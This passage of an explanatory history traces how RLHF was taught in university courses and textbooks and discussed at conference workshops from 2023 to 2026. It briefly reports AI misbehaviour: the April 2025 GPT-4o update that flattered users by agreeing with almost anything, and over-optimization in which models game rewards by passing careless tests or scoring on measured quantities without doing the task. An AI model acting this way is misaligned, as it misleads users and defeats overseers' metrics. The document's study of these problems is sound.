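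Post-training had also always cost much less than pretraining, including for InstructGPT. Universities could take it up because Meta had paid for the pretraining, and Tülu 3 also starts from a Meta model, Llama 3.1. Unequal access to compute still shapes what people submit to conferences. For example, an ICML workshop in July 2026 on training models with real-world feedback invited proof-of-concept papers of two to four pages from researchers without access to large amounts of compute.

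## University courses and textbooks

By the autumn of 2023, a lecturer could give students a public set of comparisons, a model to train and code that ran on a single graphics processor. It was less obvious what to teach first. RLHF draws on reinforcement learning, language modeling, statistics and the study of how people choose, and lecturers tended to approach it from whichever of these they already knew. Syllabi from seven universities, six American and one German, show how much the courses differed. The sample is small, and all of it comes from computer science or language technology. Lecturers also decide whether to put a course page online, and schedules change after they are posted. The syllabi therefore show what some specialists took the subject to be, but not how many students learned it.

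### Human choice at Stanford

In autumn 2023, Stanford University taught a graduate course, Machine Learning from Human Preferences (CS329H). According to the course description, learning from preferences had advanced the state of the art in language modeling, but each subfield had largely reinvented the methods for itself. The course covered RLHF for language models in the seventeenth of nineteen meetings, on November 29, in a guest lecture by Lambert, then at Hugging Face.

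Most of the earlier meetings dealt with human choice. For the first lecture after the introduction, students read Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior*, from 1959, and Train's 1985 book on forecasting demand for cars. Both belong to discrete choice, the branch of economics and psychology that infers what people value from the options they pick. The additional reading for that lecture included the DPO paper, then a preprint a few months old, which fits the topic because DPO's loss is a discrete choice model.

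Students then led sessions on human biases, choosing informative questions to ask people, and metric elicitation, in which people compare classifiers to show which errors they mind most. They also covered bandits, the problem of learning which of several options is best by trying them repeatedly. A psychologist and two marketing scholars came for an open discussion, and two guests lectured on mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to answer truthfully.

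The three readings for Lambert's lecture were Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and a new paper on how researchers collect feedback. InstructGPT was not among them, although it had appeared in the opening lecture. For the final lecture, on open questions, the class read a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning and the critique of RLHF that Casper and colleagues had published that summer.

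Sanmi Koyejo, who taught the course, had opened it with applications far from chatbots, such as tuning an exoskeleton's walking pattern by asking the wearer which of two gaits felt better. The slides for that lecture, *Introduction* (Koyejo, 2023), also listed assumptions that would recur throughout the term. Researchers usually assume that people are rational, roughly in the sense that a fixed reward function explains their choices, and fit those choices with models of a highly restricted form. They had done little work on whether human biases matter or on how to combine many people's preferences when training a model. Koyejo added that people working on robots and reinforcement learning choose their questions carefully, while people working on language mostly don't, and asked whether this matters.

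The list covers InstructGPT's assumptions about people, which are that a labeler's choice shows what the labeler wants and that one reward model can represent many people. It leaves out the assumptions about training, which concern the KL penalty and the need for reinforcement learning. A course that starts with how people choose will naturally question the data more than the optimizer.

Koyejo called the course a "topics course" and set no homework or exams. Students presented papers, wrote up lectures, revised them with the course staff, and did a research project. A year later, the Stanford course's schedule had four homework assignments and no session named for RLHF. Social choice theory had moved up to the third week, and one of the last guests was Colin Megill of Polis, a tool for collecting and mapping the opinions of large groups.

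Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) has eighteen sessions in five units, with one session on RLHF and the next on DPO. The course page describes the course as "one subject, assembled from six fields that rarely talk", but its summary lists five: psychometrics (the measurement of abilities and attitudes from people's answers), discrete choice, reinforcement learning, information retrieval and normative theory.

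Seven sessions come before RLHF. After the introduction, students learn the Bradley–Terry model and then the random utility models behind it. A random utility model assumes that an option's value to a person on one occasion is a fixed score plus random noise,

$$u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and that the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the chance of picking one option over another is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Further sessions cover how to estimate the scores from data and how to design the most informative comparisons. By the time they reach RLHF, students know the reward model's formula, one story about where it comes from, and how to fit it. Only the language model and the training of the policy are new.

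After DPO, the course covers methods that act on preferences while still learning them, then "inversion", which includes correcting for style and for people's limited ability to reason. Two sessions near the end cover aggregation, one of them on theorems about the limits of any voting rule. The course page lists "RLHF variations or improvements" among eight suggested directions for student projects.

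Assessment has changed too. Students in 2026 take three closed-book quizzes and two oral exams, and they lose marks for missing too many of eight weekly interviews with an AI system. A project still counts for half the grade, but students must first hand in a pre-analysis plan, which sets out everything except the experiments. Such plans are more common in economics and psychology than in machine learning. Chatbots may be the reason for the quizzes and oral exams, since they have made written work a poor test of what a student knows. A lecturer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst gives that reason for his own quizzes. This explanation is at least as good as the alternative, that by 2026 the subject had enough settled content to examine people on.

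### Robots, language models and bandits elsewhere

Brown's (2023) course at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, reached InstructGPT through robotics. It began with behavioral cloning, in which a system copies what an expert did in each situation. It then covered interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person approves or disapproves while the system acts (one reading was about training the controller of a prosthesis), and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behavior what reward they are pursuing. Two sessions on preferences followed, the first on Christiano and colleagues and *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the second on InstructGPT.

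InstructGPT looks less novel to someone who has taken these sessions in order. Its first step, fine-tuning on the labelers' demonstrations, is behavioral cloning. Its reward model serves the same purpose as inverse reinforcement learning, for tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate. Brown set homework on behavioral cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, and the RLHF homework was due nine days after the InstructGPT class. The rest of the term covered alignment, robots that share control with their users, algorithms for teaching, and catastrophic risks from AI.

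The Amherst lecturer, Scott Niekum, took a similar approach the following spring in *CS 690*, Human-Centric Machine Learning (Niekum, 2024). He then spent seven consecutive classes on RLHF and its weaknesses, more than any of the other courses. Two were on the method, and five were on models of human preference, performance guarantees, open challenges, better assumptions about people, and fine-grained preferences. The course had no textbook. Students wrote a critique of the readings before each class, and in some weeks a student had to play one of three roles: a journal reviewer checking whether the evidence supported the claims, an "archaeologist" tracing one older paper that shaped the reading and one newer paper that used it, or a researcher proposing a follow-up.

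Two years later, Niekum (2026) had retitled *CS 690S* AI Alignment. The course kept most of its opening material on imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, and two classes on RLHF, divided into direct and indirect methods. It dropped the class on open challenges in RLHF, and its second half now covered mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a trained network compute), unlearning, red teaming, adversarial robustness and deception. In 2024 the course had centered on RLHF, with a few classes on AI safety, but by 2026 RLHF was one of several methods it covered for controlling AI systems. Niekum also now allowed generative AI, which he had banned from all written work in 2024, everywhere except in frequent short quizzes that made up a fifth of the grade.

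The University of Wisconsin–Madison's 2023 course *Foundation Models & the Future of Machine Learning* taught RLHF as part of language modeling. It covered transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models), prompting, reasoning and fine-tuning before giving RLHF one lecture in October. Because students might not have known reinforcement learning, the lecturer, Fred Sala, reviewed states, actions, rewards and policies in a few slides before presenting the three steps of RLHF.

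Judging by the other lecturers' schedules, Sala spent more time than they did on why supervised fine-tuning isn't enough. His argument, which he credits to a blog post by Yoav Goldberg and through it to a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman, concerns factual questions. If a labeler writes a correct answer that the model hasn't learned, supervised training still pushes the model to produce it, which trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Under reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answer, and a made-up one will usually get a low reward. Sala then suggested training a model to abstain by giving a high reward for a correct answer, a medium one for "I don't know", and a negative one for a wrong answer.

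If those rewards are 1 for a right answer, 0 for not answering and −1 for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from answering, so answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above one half. With −3 for a wrong answer, the threshold rises to three quarters. This scheme needs a reward that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but a reward model trained on labelers' preferences only predicts what labelers like. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem when it launched ChatGPT. Sala's lecture ended with the critique by Casper and colleagues, sorted into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy, and with a slide on DPO.

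Saarland University offered two quite different seminars within a year. One, the *Seminar on Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), which the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems hosted online, had no weekly classes. Each student wrote two-page reports on the same six papers, in the format of a machine learning conference, then did a project alone and submitted working code. The first three papers were Christiano and colleagues' paper, InstructGPT and DPO. In the other three, language models help reinforcement learning agents by guiding exploration, designing rewards or making decisions. The organizers treated RLHF as one of two ways the fields could help each other.

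The following summer, Hahn taught a seminar on aligning language models, open to students of language technology and computer science. After one lecture on language models, the class read the PPO paper and InstructGPT together under the heading "Reinforcement learning background", and DPO a week later. It then covered Constitutional AI, models that handle images, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whose opinions language models reflect. Casper and colleagues' paper was in a session on the limitations of alignment. For the optional term paper, students wrote 25 to 50 prompts to probe a finished model, for instance on its moral views, or found a new angle on an existing benchmark. Neither option involved training a model, so students could do the work without much computing power.

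The University of Illinois Chicago came at RLHF from theory. *CS 594* (2025), on RLHF theory for alignment and fine-tuning, asked for probability, linear algebra and some measure theory, and spent its first five weeks almost entirely on bandits. In the basic version, a learner has several options and tries one per round, seeing the payoff of only that option. Theorists judge a method by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by picking the best option every time:

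$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$. The simplest method the class analyzed tries every option a fixed number of times and then commits to the one that did best. It may commit to the wrong option if it runs too few trials, and it wastes rounds on bad options if it runs too many. Much of the theory is about finding methods that do better.

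At the end of September the class reached dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. Two weeks later it added context, so that the best option depends on the situation. RLHF data collection fits this description if the prompt is the context and the two answers are the options. The course then covered Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, and reached PPO in the second half of November. No session had RLHF in its title, but the schedule was unfinished, and the course description also listed material on language models and on checking whether a system is aligned.

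Students earned 15% of their grade by posting one unsolved problem a week and explaining why it mattered. This assignment only makes sense if the lecturer believes the theory is new enough for students to find gaps in it.

A University of Washington course in autumn 2025 reversed Utah's order. After one lecture on the basics of reinforcement learning, it covered RLHF for language models, then RLHF for individual users and RLVR. Inverse reinforcement learning came in the fourth week, under "learning from humans beyond LLMs", followed by robots.

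The table shows how many meetings each course held before its first one on RLHF, including the introduction but not holidays. It omits the Saarland seminar that had no classes.

| Course | Meetings before RLHF | Taught mainly as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford University, 2023 | 16 | Human choice |
| Brown, Utah, 2023 | 9 | Learning from people, with robots as the main case |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023 | 11 | Language modeling |
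| Niekum, Amherst, 2024 | 8 | Reinforcement learning from people |
| Hahn, Saarland, 2024 | 1 | Alignment of language models |
| *CS 594*, Illinois Chicago, 2025 | No session of that name | Theory of bandits and reinforcement learning |
| University of Washington, 2025 | 1 | Reinforcement learning for language models |
| Niekum, Amherst, 2026 | 11 | AI alignment |
| Stanford University, 2026 | 7 | Human choice |

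Courses have not moved RLHF in a consistent direction over time, as Stanford now teaches it earlier in the course and Amherst later. Its position depends on what the lecturer counts as a prerequisite, and courses differ widely on this. A student could finish the Wisconsin course without encountering discrete choice, and the Chicago schedule has no session on how a language model works.

The reading lists overlap much more than the schedules do. Stanford, Utah and Saarland assigned Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. Utah and both Saarland seminars assigned InstructGPT. Stanford and both Saarland seminars assigned DPO, which Wisconsin covered in lecture. Three of the courses include Casper and colleagues' critique, a long list of the method's faults. By the middle of 2024, the subject therefore had a small canon that already included criticism of the method.

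### The Stanford textbook

Two books have tried to bring this material together, and they overlap less than you might expect. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, grew out of the lecture notes for CS329H in 2023 and 2024. The online book has seven chapters in three parts. The Chicago course lists it among its seven texts, beside standard works on bandits and reinforcement learning.

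The opening chapter covers models of choice, focusing on an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which holds that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this axiom when extended to a choice among several options. The probability of choosing option $i$ is $e^{r_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_j}$ over all available options $j$, so the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ whatever else is available.

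A population can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even if no individual does. Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones, so they split evenly between a short answer A and a long answer B. Now add C, another long answer that everyone likes exactly as much as B. Every pair still splits evenly, so a model that assumes IIA gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each will get a third of the choices. In fact, A keeps its half and the two long answers get a quarter each. The pairwise data fit the model perfectly, so they can't reveal the error. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo describe this kind of variation between people as the key limitation of IIA, and they note that DPO and Elo ratings both rely on the axiom.

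The next chapter is about estimating scores, and it explains something that the comparison with chess ratings leaves out. Elo isn't merely similar to the Bradley–Terry model. It is a way of fitting it, one game at a time. If $P$ is the predicted chance of the result that occurred, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the winner's score is $-(1-P)$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$r_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow r_{\text{winner}} + \eta\,(1-P), \qquad r_{\text{loser}} \leftarrow r_{\text{loser}} - \eta\,(1-P)$$

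This is the Elo update, apart from the choice of units. With a step size of 0.1 and a favorite that has a 73% chance of winning, each score moves by 0.027 if the favorite wins and by 0.073 if it loses.

Chapter 3 covers how to choose which comparisons to pay for. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For the difference between two scores in the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 when the two answers are evenly matched and about 0.048 when the model already gives one of them a 95% chance of being preferred, so a labeler who judges the lopsided pair provides less than a fifth as much information for the same pay. The chapter turns Koyejo's 2023 remark about careless questions into a method and applies it to robot movements and to DPO. Chapter 4 covers decisions under uncertainty, including dueling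 bandits and cooperation between people and machines.

The last part is about society. Chapter 5 covers social choice theory, a case study of Community Notes (which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts), and the design of systems that reward honest answers. Chapter 6 discusses whose preferences should count and identifies where technical choices in the pipeline carry value judgments. A short concluding chapter lists open problems, such as using feedback richer than pairwise comparisons.

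The book covers remarkably little reinforcement learning, although RLHF is among the methods it teaches. The foundations of reinforcement learning get one optional section in chapter 4, which instructors can skip "without loss of continuity". The chapter summaries mention neither PPO nor over-optimization. The book discusses limitations in warning boxes beside each method, at the point where an assumption is introduced, and asks instructors to give them the same weight as the methods. This suits assumptions about people, but it is less helpful for failures that appear only after a policy has trained for a while against an imperfect reward.

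The book's suggested use also departs somewhat from its aims. The recommended path for practitioners and applied courses covers chapters 1, 2 and 4, so the people most likely to build a system for many users can finish without reading about disagreement or fairness. Stanford University's *Teaching Materials*, the book's page for instructors, offers slides for six chapters but problem sets for only the first four. The last two of those six chapters do have exercises, but an instructor who relies on the ready-made problem sets will test students on the mathematics of choice and leave the question of whose choices matter to class discussion.

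### Lambert's textbook

Lambert began his book as a website in May 2024 and finished a first full version in April 2025. The print edition has 312 pages. He says in the introduction that he wrote it because important parts of the RLHF workflow had no canonical reference, and he describes it as a quick book for getting started rather than a comprehensive textbook. Manning, the publisher, markets it to working engineers as well as students and promises that it skips academic detail in favor of practical value.

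The book has seventeen short chapters, organized by the steps of training a model. Three introduce the history and the objective. Six cover the training pipeline: instruction fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning (PPO and several simpler relatives), reasoning, DPO and its variants, and rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of many answers and the model trains on those. Four are about data and preferences, and the last four cover over-optimization, ways to limit it, evaluation, and the character of finished products. The longest part of the book covers material that is optional in the Stanford book. The theory of choice, the Stanford book's main subject, is mostly confined to one chapter, "The Nature of Preferences".

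In a November 2024 draft of Lambert's book, *The Basics of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chapter 2 described RLHF as combining three traditions: the philosophy and economics of preference, optimal control, and deep learning. Each tradition brought its own assumptions about what a preference is. This material is now in chapter 10, after the whole training pipeline. The chapter still argues that these mixed origins produced presumptions about the tools of RLHF that "often do not apply in practice", and it refers readers to research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve populations whose members want different things. But the book has no chapter on how to combine their preferences or on which comparisons to collect for a given budget.

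Lambert gives a whole chapter to over-optimization, which the Stanford book barely touches. He writes that it is inevitable because a reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want. He separates the version that researchers can measure from the broader complaint that too much RLHF makes a model worse to use, and calls his treatment of both cursory. *Lecture 9*, from the course that goes with the book, starts with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update three days later. An engineer would learn more from this case than from an axiom, though it doesn't show when a metric can be trusted.

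Lambert argues in the book that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the next token of a good answer, while RLHF trains it on judgments of whole answers and also shows it what to avoid. In his view, RLHF mostly changes a model's style, in a broad sense that includes warmth, format and concision. He thinks of post-training as elicitation, which draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season improving a car around a fixed chassis. As evidence, he cites a small open model from Ai2 whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with pretraining largely unchanged.

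Lambert rejects a stronger claim, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that alignment mainly teaches a model which format to answer in, so a fairly small set of examples is enough. He thinks a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior a great deal but don't carry over to harder abilities. He has also begun to limit his own elicitation theory. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. As that share grows, Lambert expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training recipes, the kind most academic work uses.

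He also calls RLHF an unusually academic field, in which published results are often noisy and hard to reproduce, and advises readers to read several papers on each topic before believing any of them. Comparisons of DPO and PPO have reached conflicting conclusions, which supports his advice.

Lambert's additions to the book over two years follow the field's shift from RLHF to post-training more broadly. The chapters he drafted in 2024 covered rejection sampling, regularization, preferences and reward models, all parts of the classic RLHF recipe. He expanded the material on reasoning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in June 2025 and added a chapter on tool use a month later. By the time of the print edition, he was describing RLHF as one piece of post-training, and the subtitle mentions both alignment and post-training. Lambert now says he may write a second edition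 in a few years and rename it as a book about post-training.

General textbooks now cover the subject too. The third edition of *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard introduction to language technology by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, has been online in draft for years and now includes a chapter that covers learning from human preferences. Its readers are often undergraduates with no particular interest in alignment, who learn the method as part of how language models are made.

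## Workshops, tutorials and surveys

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the large conferences set aside days for tutorials and workshops that outside groups propose and run. To get a slot, organizers have to describe their subject and intended audience in about a page. These descriptions are partly advertising, but they also show how people understood RLHF from year to year.

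### Three meetings in 2023

Hundreds of people attended the RLHF tutorial that Lambert, then at Hugging Face, and Dmitry Ustalov of Toloka gave at ICML in Honolulu in July 2023. Ustalov wrote afterward that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked who wanted to do RLHF, but that five or perhaps ten people kept their hands up when he asked who wanted to annotate the data.

Ustalov's half of the tutorial covered annotation. He had studied crowdsourcing since 2012, and he thinks the hard part is getting annotators to understand a task the way its designer does. Labeling projects usually catch careless workers with "golden tasks", questions whose answer the designer already knows, but a preference has no right answer. Ustalov suggested mixing in pairs in which one answer comes from a weaker model. The demonstration sets he tabulated ranged from 1,000 to 624,000 examples, and he acknowledged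 that current estimates of how much data a project needs (10,000 or more prompts for fine-tuning and 100,000 or more for preferences) came from trial and error.

Toloka (2023) also gave the audience a take-home exercise in training a model to write top-five lists, such as ideas for a Thanksgiving meal.

Lambert and Ustalov presented RLHF as a procedure for training language models, while the organizers of a workshop at the same conference placed it within a much older subject. In *CALL FOR PAPER*, Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023) wrote that recent advances had captured people's imagination but that the core ideas had been "percolating through our communities for a long time". They listed "Learning from human and AI feedback" as one of 18 topics, which also included recommender systems, search engines, marketing, econometrics, robotics and social choice theory. On the workshop's website,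 ICML's *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* (2023), they described the fine-tuning of language models as "a recent success story" and also mentioned games, self-driving vehicles and healthcare.

Four of the five organizers worked for companies, two at Google Research, one at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and one at Apple. The fifth, Viktor Bengs, was at LMU Munich. Most of the announced speakers were professors, including Koyejo, whose Stanford course began a few months later, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, who later argued for treating disagreement among labelers as a social choice problem. Thorsten Joachims of Cornell gave a talk titled *Learning from Pairwise Preferences: From Search Rankings to ChatBots* (Joachims, 2023). No organizer or announced speaker came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

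*The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning*, a workshop organized by Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, had about 40 contributed papers. Roboticists and bandit theorists wrote many of them, and the group behind DPO wrote one. William Knox, Niekum and colleagues, who questioned the usual formula connecting people's choices to rewards, also contributed.

In December, Aadirupa Saha, the organizer from Apple, gave a tutorial at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, with Aditya Gopalan of the Indian Institute of Science. *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2023) introduced the subject with examples from voting, recommender systems and ChatGPT. It then covered models of choice, dueling bandits, and "battling bandits", in which the learner offers more than two options at once. RLHF came near the end, under a heading on AI alignment.

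The battling-bandit part covered how the speed of learning changes as more options are compared at once. InstructGPT's labelers did a similar task, ranking up to nine answers. A full ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise results, while picking only the best gives eight, though the labeler reads all nine either way. Showing more answers is therefore worthwhile only if the labeler does the extra work of ranking them.

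In their abstract, Gopalan, Saha and colleagues said they wanted to encourage collaboration among bandit theorists, econometricians, roboticists and social choice researchers, whom they treated as all working on one subject.

### What the Munich survey counts as RLHF

Bengs was also one of four academics who tried to define the scope of the subject in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which they first posted in December 2023. Timo Kaufmann and Eyke Hüllermeier, like Bengs, were at LMU Munich, and Paul Weng was at Duke Kunshan University in China.

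Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF as reinforcement learning in which a person sets the objective and keeps refining it while the system learns. They don't mention language models or comparisons in the definition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the reward in advance.

They trace the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers its objective from comparisons or rankings. The name "RLHF" appeared roughly a decade later, in papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and at first it meant the same thing as the older name. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which people now cite as the founding work of RLHF, used the older name.

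Kaufmann and colleagues propose that preference-based reinforcement learning uses only relative feedback, such as comparisons and rankings. In their scheme, RLHF also includes numerical ratings, corrections, advice on what to do next, comments in ordinary language, and signals that people give unintentionally. They present this as their own interpretation of how people use the terms. The Honolulu workshop instead treated RLHF as one branch of learning from preferences. The two schemes are compatible because the survey admits more kinds of feedback but covers only reinforcement learning, while the workshop dealt mainly with preferences but included marketing and search.

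Their definition is broad, but the survey concentrates on work that meets four narrower conditions:

1. The system learns a reward model and trains a policy on it.
2. Human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective.
3. People give feedback interactively, during learning.
4. The system doesn't have to wait for a person at each step.

InstructGPT only partly fits the survey's description of RLHF. In the survey's generic algorithm, the system repeatedly asks people about its latest behavior, updates the reward model, and trains the policy a little more. The reward model therefore changes while the policy is learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as a difficulty particular to RLHF. OpenAI's labelers did most of their comparisons before PPO started, and the reward model then stayed fixed. InstructGPT's first step, imitating demonstrations, also falls outside the survey's scope.

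DPO does not meet the first condition, but Kaufmann and colleagues still count it as RLHF and give it a short subsection. They note that researchers had almost stopped training policies directly on human feedback before language models revived interest in the idea. Their survey continues a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, which mostly covered methods with no reward model. On this account, DPO returned to an older approach, and InstructGPT's separate reward model followed the approach common in the years between.

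The second condition excludes much of the recent work on language models, including preference datasets labeled by GPT-4 and RLVR, in which a program does the judging. The condition was reasonable in 2023 because the survey mainly covers control problems such as robotics, but you can't use these conditions to decide which of today's papers are about RLHF.

### Workshops on models of human feedback

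In July 2024, seven researchers ran a workshop at ICML in Vienna to question what the field took for granted about human feedback. Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues wrote in *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* that current approaches mostly "rely on highly questionable assumptions" about the meaning of that feedback. On the workshop's site for ICML (2024), they gave three examples: researchers typically assume that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that everyone gives similar feedback and holds similar opinions. They added that the community had left such assumptions mostly unchallenged and often reused simple models without checking whether they were suitable.

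"Mostly unchallenged" was too strong by then, because Ouyang and colleagues had added caveats to their own use of labelers' choices, Koyejo had listed similar assumptions in his first lecture in 2023, and the critique by Casper and colleagues was a year old. The complaint describes practice more accurately, since InstructGPT's reward model and DPO used the same Bradley–Terry loss, and most later methods kept it.

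Six of the seven organizers worked at universities or public institutes. Thomas Kleine Buening was at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Niekum was at Amherst, and the others were at TU Darmstadt, Neuchâtel, the University of Texas at Austin and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The seventh, Saha, was still at Apple. The organizers invited researchers in computational social choice, behavioral psychology and economics. The speakers included Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, who works on social choice, and Tracy Liu of Tsinghua, a behavioral economist. The labs had a smaller part, with a speaker and a panelist from Google DeepMind.

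The workshop returned in Vancouver in July 2025. The organizers reused the earlier text on the ICML (2025) site, including the sentence about unchallenged assumptions. Kleine Buening was the only organizer to stay on, and the new organizers included researchers from Georgia Tech, Berkeley and Cornell. The program by Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues, *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, lists talks by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins on what AI researchers can learn from how human societies align their members, and by Valentina Pyatkin of Ai2 on the limits of preferences. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 critique, sat on the panel.

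The program also lists about 60 posters. Six have a form of "personalization" in their titles, and two are about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Others deal with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), the diagnosis of rare diseases, or advertising. Judging by the titles, more posters offered new training methods than studied how people give feedback, which gives some support to the organizers' complaint.

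### The complaint from human–computer interaction

Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Labeling is partly an HCI design problem, as Ustalov's advice on instructions and interfaces suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues had placed RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and HCI.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, found the voice of their own community, human-computer interaction (HCI), "notably absent" from the growing list of alignment workshops. They named three from 2024, including the first workshop on models of human feedback. The workshops' invitations largely support this. The 18 topics for the 2023 workshop don't include HCI, and the organizers of the 2024 and 2025 workshops listed psychology and economics, but not HCI, among the disciplines they wanted.

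Shen and colleagues also argue that RLHF adapts the model to people but people adapt to the model too, so feedback from last year's users may not reflect what next year's users want. They want research on interfaces that let people steer and criticize a system while they use it, and on ways to measure alignment for communities as well as individuals.

Shen and colleagues had a reason to stress the gap, because they were proposing a workshop for the April 2026 meeting of CHI, the main HCI conference. They also had evidence of demand. Their workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, received more than 100 submissions in 2025, and over 100 people filled the room for a session at CHI the same year. The 11 people behind the proposal included Hua Shen of NYU Shanghai, Brad Myers of Carnegie Mellon and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI.

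Machine learning conferences had begun to respond by the time the proposal appeared. Shen presented a NeurIPS tutorial on human–AI alignment in 2025 with Mitchell Gordon, Adam Tauman Kalai and Yoshua Bengio. The organizers of a 2026 workshop on pluralistic alignment, described below, named HCI among the fields they wanted to include.

### Rewards without a human judge

While these groups argued over how to model people, others were working on rewards that need no human judgment. RLVR is the simplest case. In a common version, the model writes $n$ answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to the weight

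$$w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a math problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, and the same is true if all eight are right. The problems therefore have to be hard enough to fail sometimes and easy enough to solve sometimes. (Some widely used algorithms also rescale the weights.)

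When a program judges the answers, nobody has to work out what a labeler's choice meant or how to combine labelers who disagree. Xu and colleagues had already used this approach when they trained a model with PPO and rewarded it for programs that passed test cases. Over-optimization is still possible, since a model can find a wrong answer that passes a carelessly written test. The approach also works only where a program can check the answer, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to write.

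The organizers of *RLxF*, an ICML workshop in Seoul on July 10, 2026, wanted to extend RLHF to "world feedback", meaning signals that physical, digital, economic or social systems produce as an agent acts, such as energy use, response times, health indicators and market responses. The x in the name stands for the source of the feedback. The organizers, listed by ICML as Shao-Hua Sun and Xingyou Song, wrote that an exclusive focus on human signals limits "scalability, objectivity, and task coverage".

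The case for using meter readings as feedback is good on scalability, because human comparisons cost Dubois and colleagues $300 per thousand and a meter can take readings all day for almost nothing. It is also good on coverage, because a labeler can't tell how much electricity a program will use by reading its code.

The claim about objectivity is weaker. Suppose a data center can run in two ways. The first uses 10 units of energy and answers requests in 1 second, and the second uses 8 units and takes 1.5 seconds. If the reward is

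$$R = -\text{energy} - \lambda \times \text{seconds}$$

then the second scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is less than 4. Both measurements are objective, but $\lambda$ is the price someone puts on a user's time, and no instrument can supply it. The users might also disagree about it, just as labelers disagree about answers.

Agents can also exploit world feedback by scoring well on the measured quantity without doing the task. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem with hand-written rewards, which are also hard to get right. These difficulties helped lead people to RLHF. The workshop's organizers partly address the problem by asking how to handle noisy and delayed signals and how to combine them with human input.

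Two days before the workshop, ICML held a session of talks called *Oral 3B Reinforcement Learning*, subtitled "RLHF and Post-training". Only two of its four papers were about learning from human preferences. One presented a method meant to stop reward models from favoring long or stylish answers, and the other presented a way to teach robots from a handful of comparisons. A third paper described a way to reward a speech translator for speed while trying to preserve its quality.

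The other paper, on a research assistant named DR Tulu, came from a team that included Hamish Ivison, who had led the comparison of DPO and PPO at the University of Washington and Ai2. The team argues that RLVR on short questions with checkable answers doesn't carry over to long reports. It instead used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a report, and revised them during training as the model's searches found new information. The team reports that its 8-billion-parameter model beat a leading open system by an average of 15.6% on four tests of long-form research and roughly matched OpenAI's product. Rubrics are a compromise between checking answers with a program and asking labelers which answer they prefer, and using them requires deciding who or what writes the criteria.

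### Pluralistic alignment

On July 11, the day after the world feedback workshop, ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* workshop (2026) met at the same conference center to discuss how to represent more people's judgments in training. Its organizers wrote that current methods don't capture the range of conflicting values that people hold. They asked for papers on handling disagreement among annotators, ways of reaching consensus, democratic processes for deciding what an AI system should value, and what to do when one group's values offend another.

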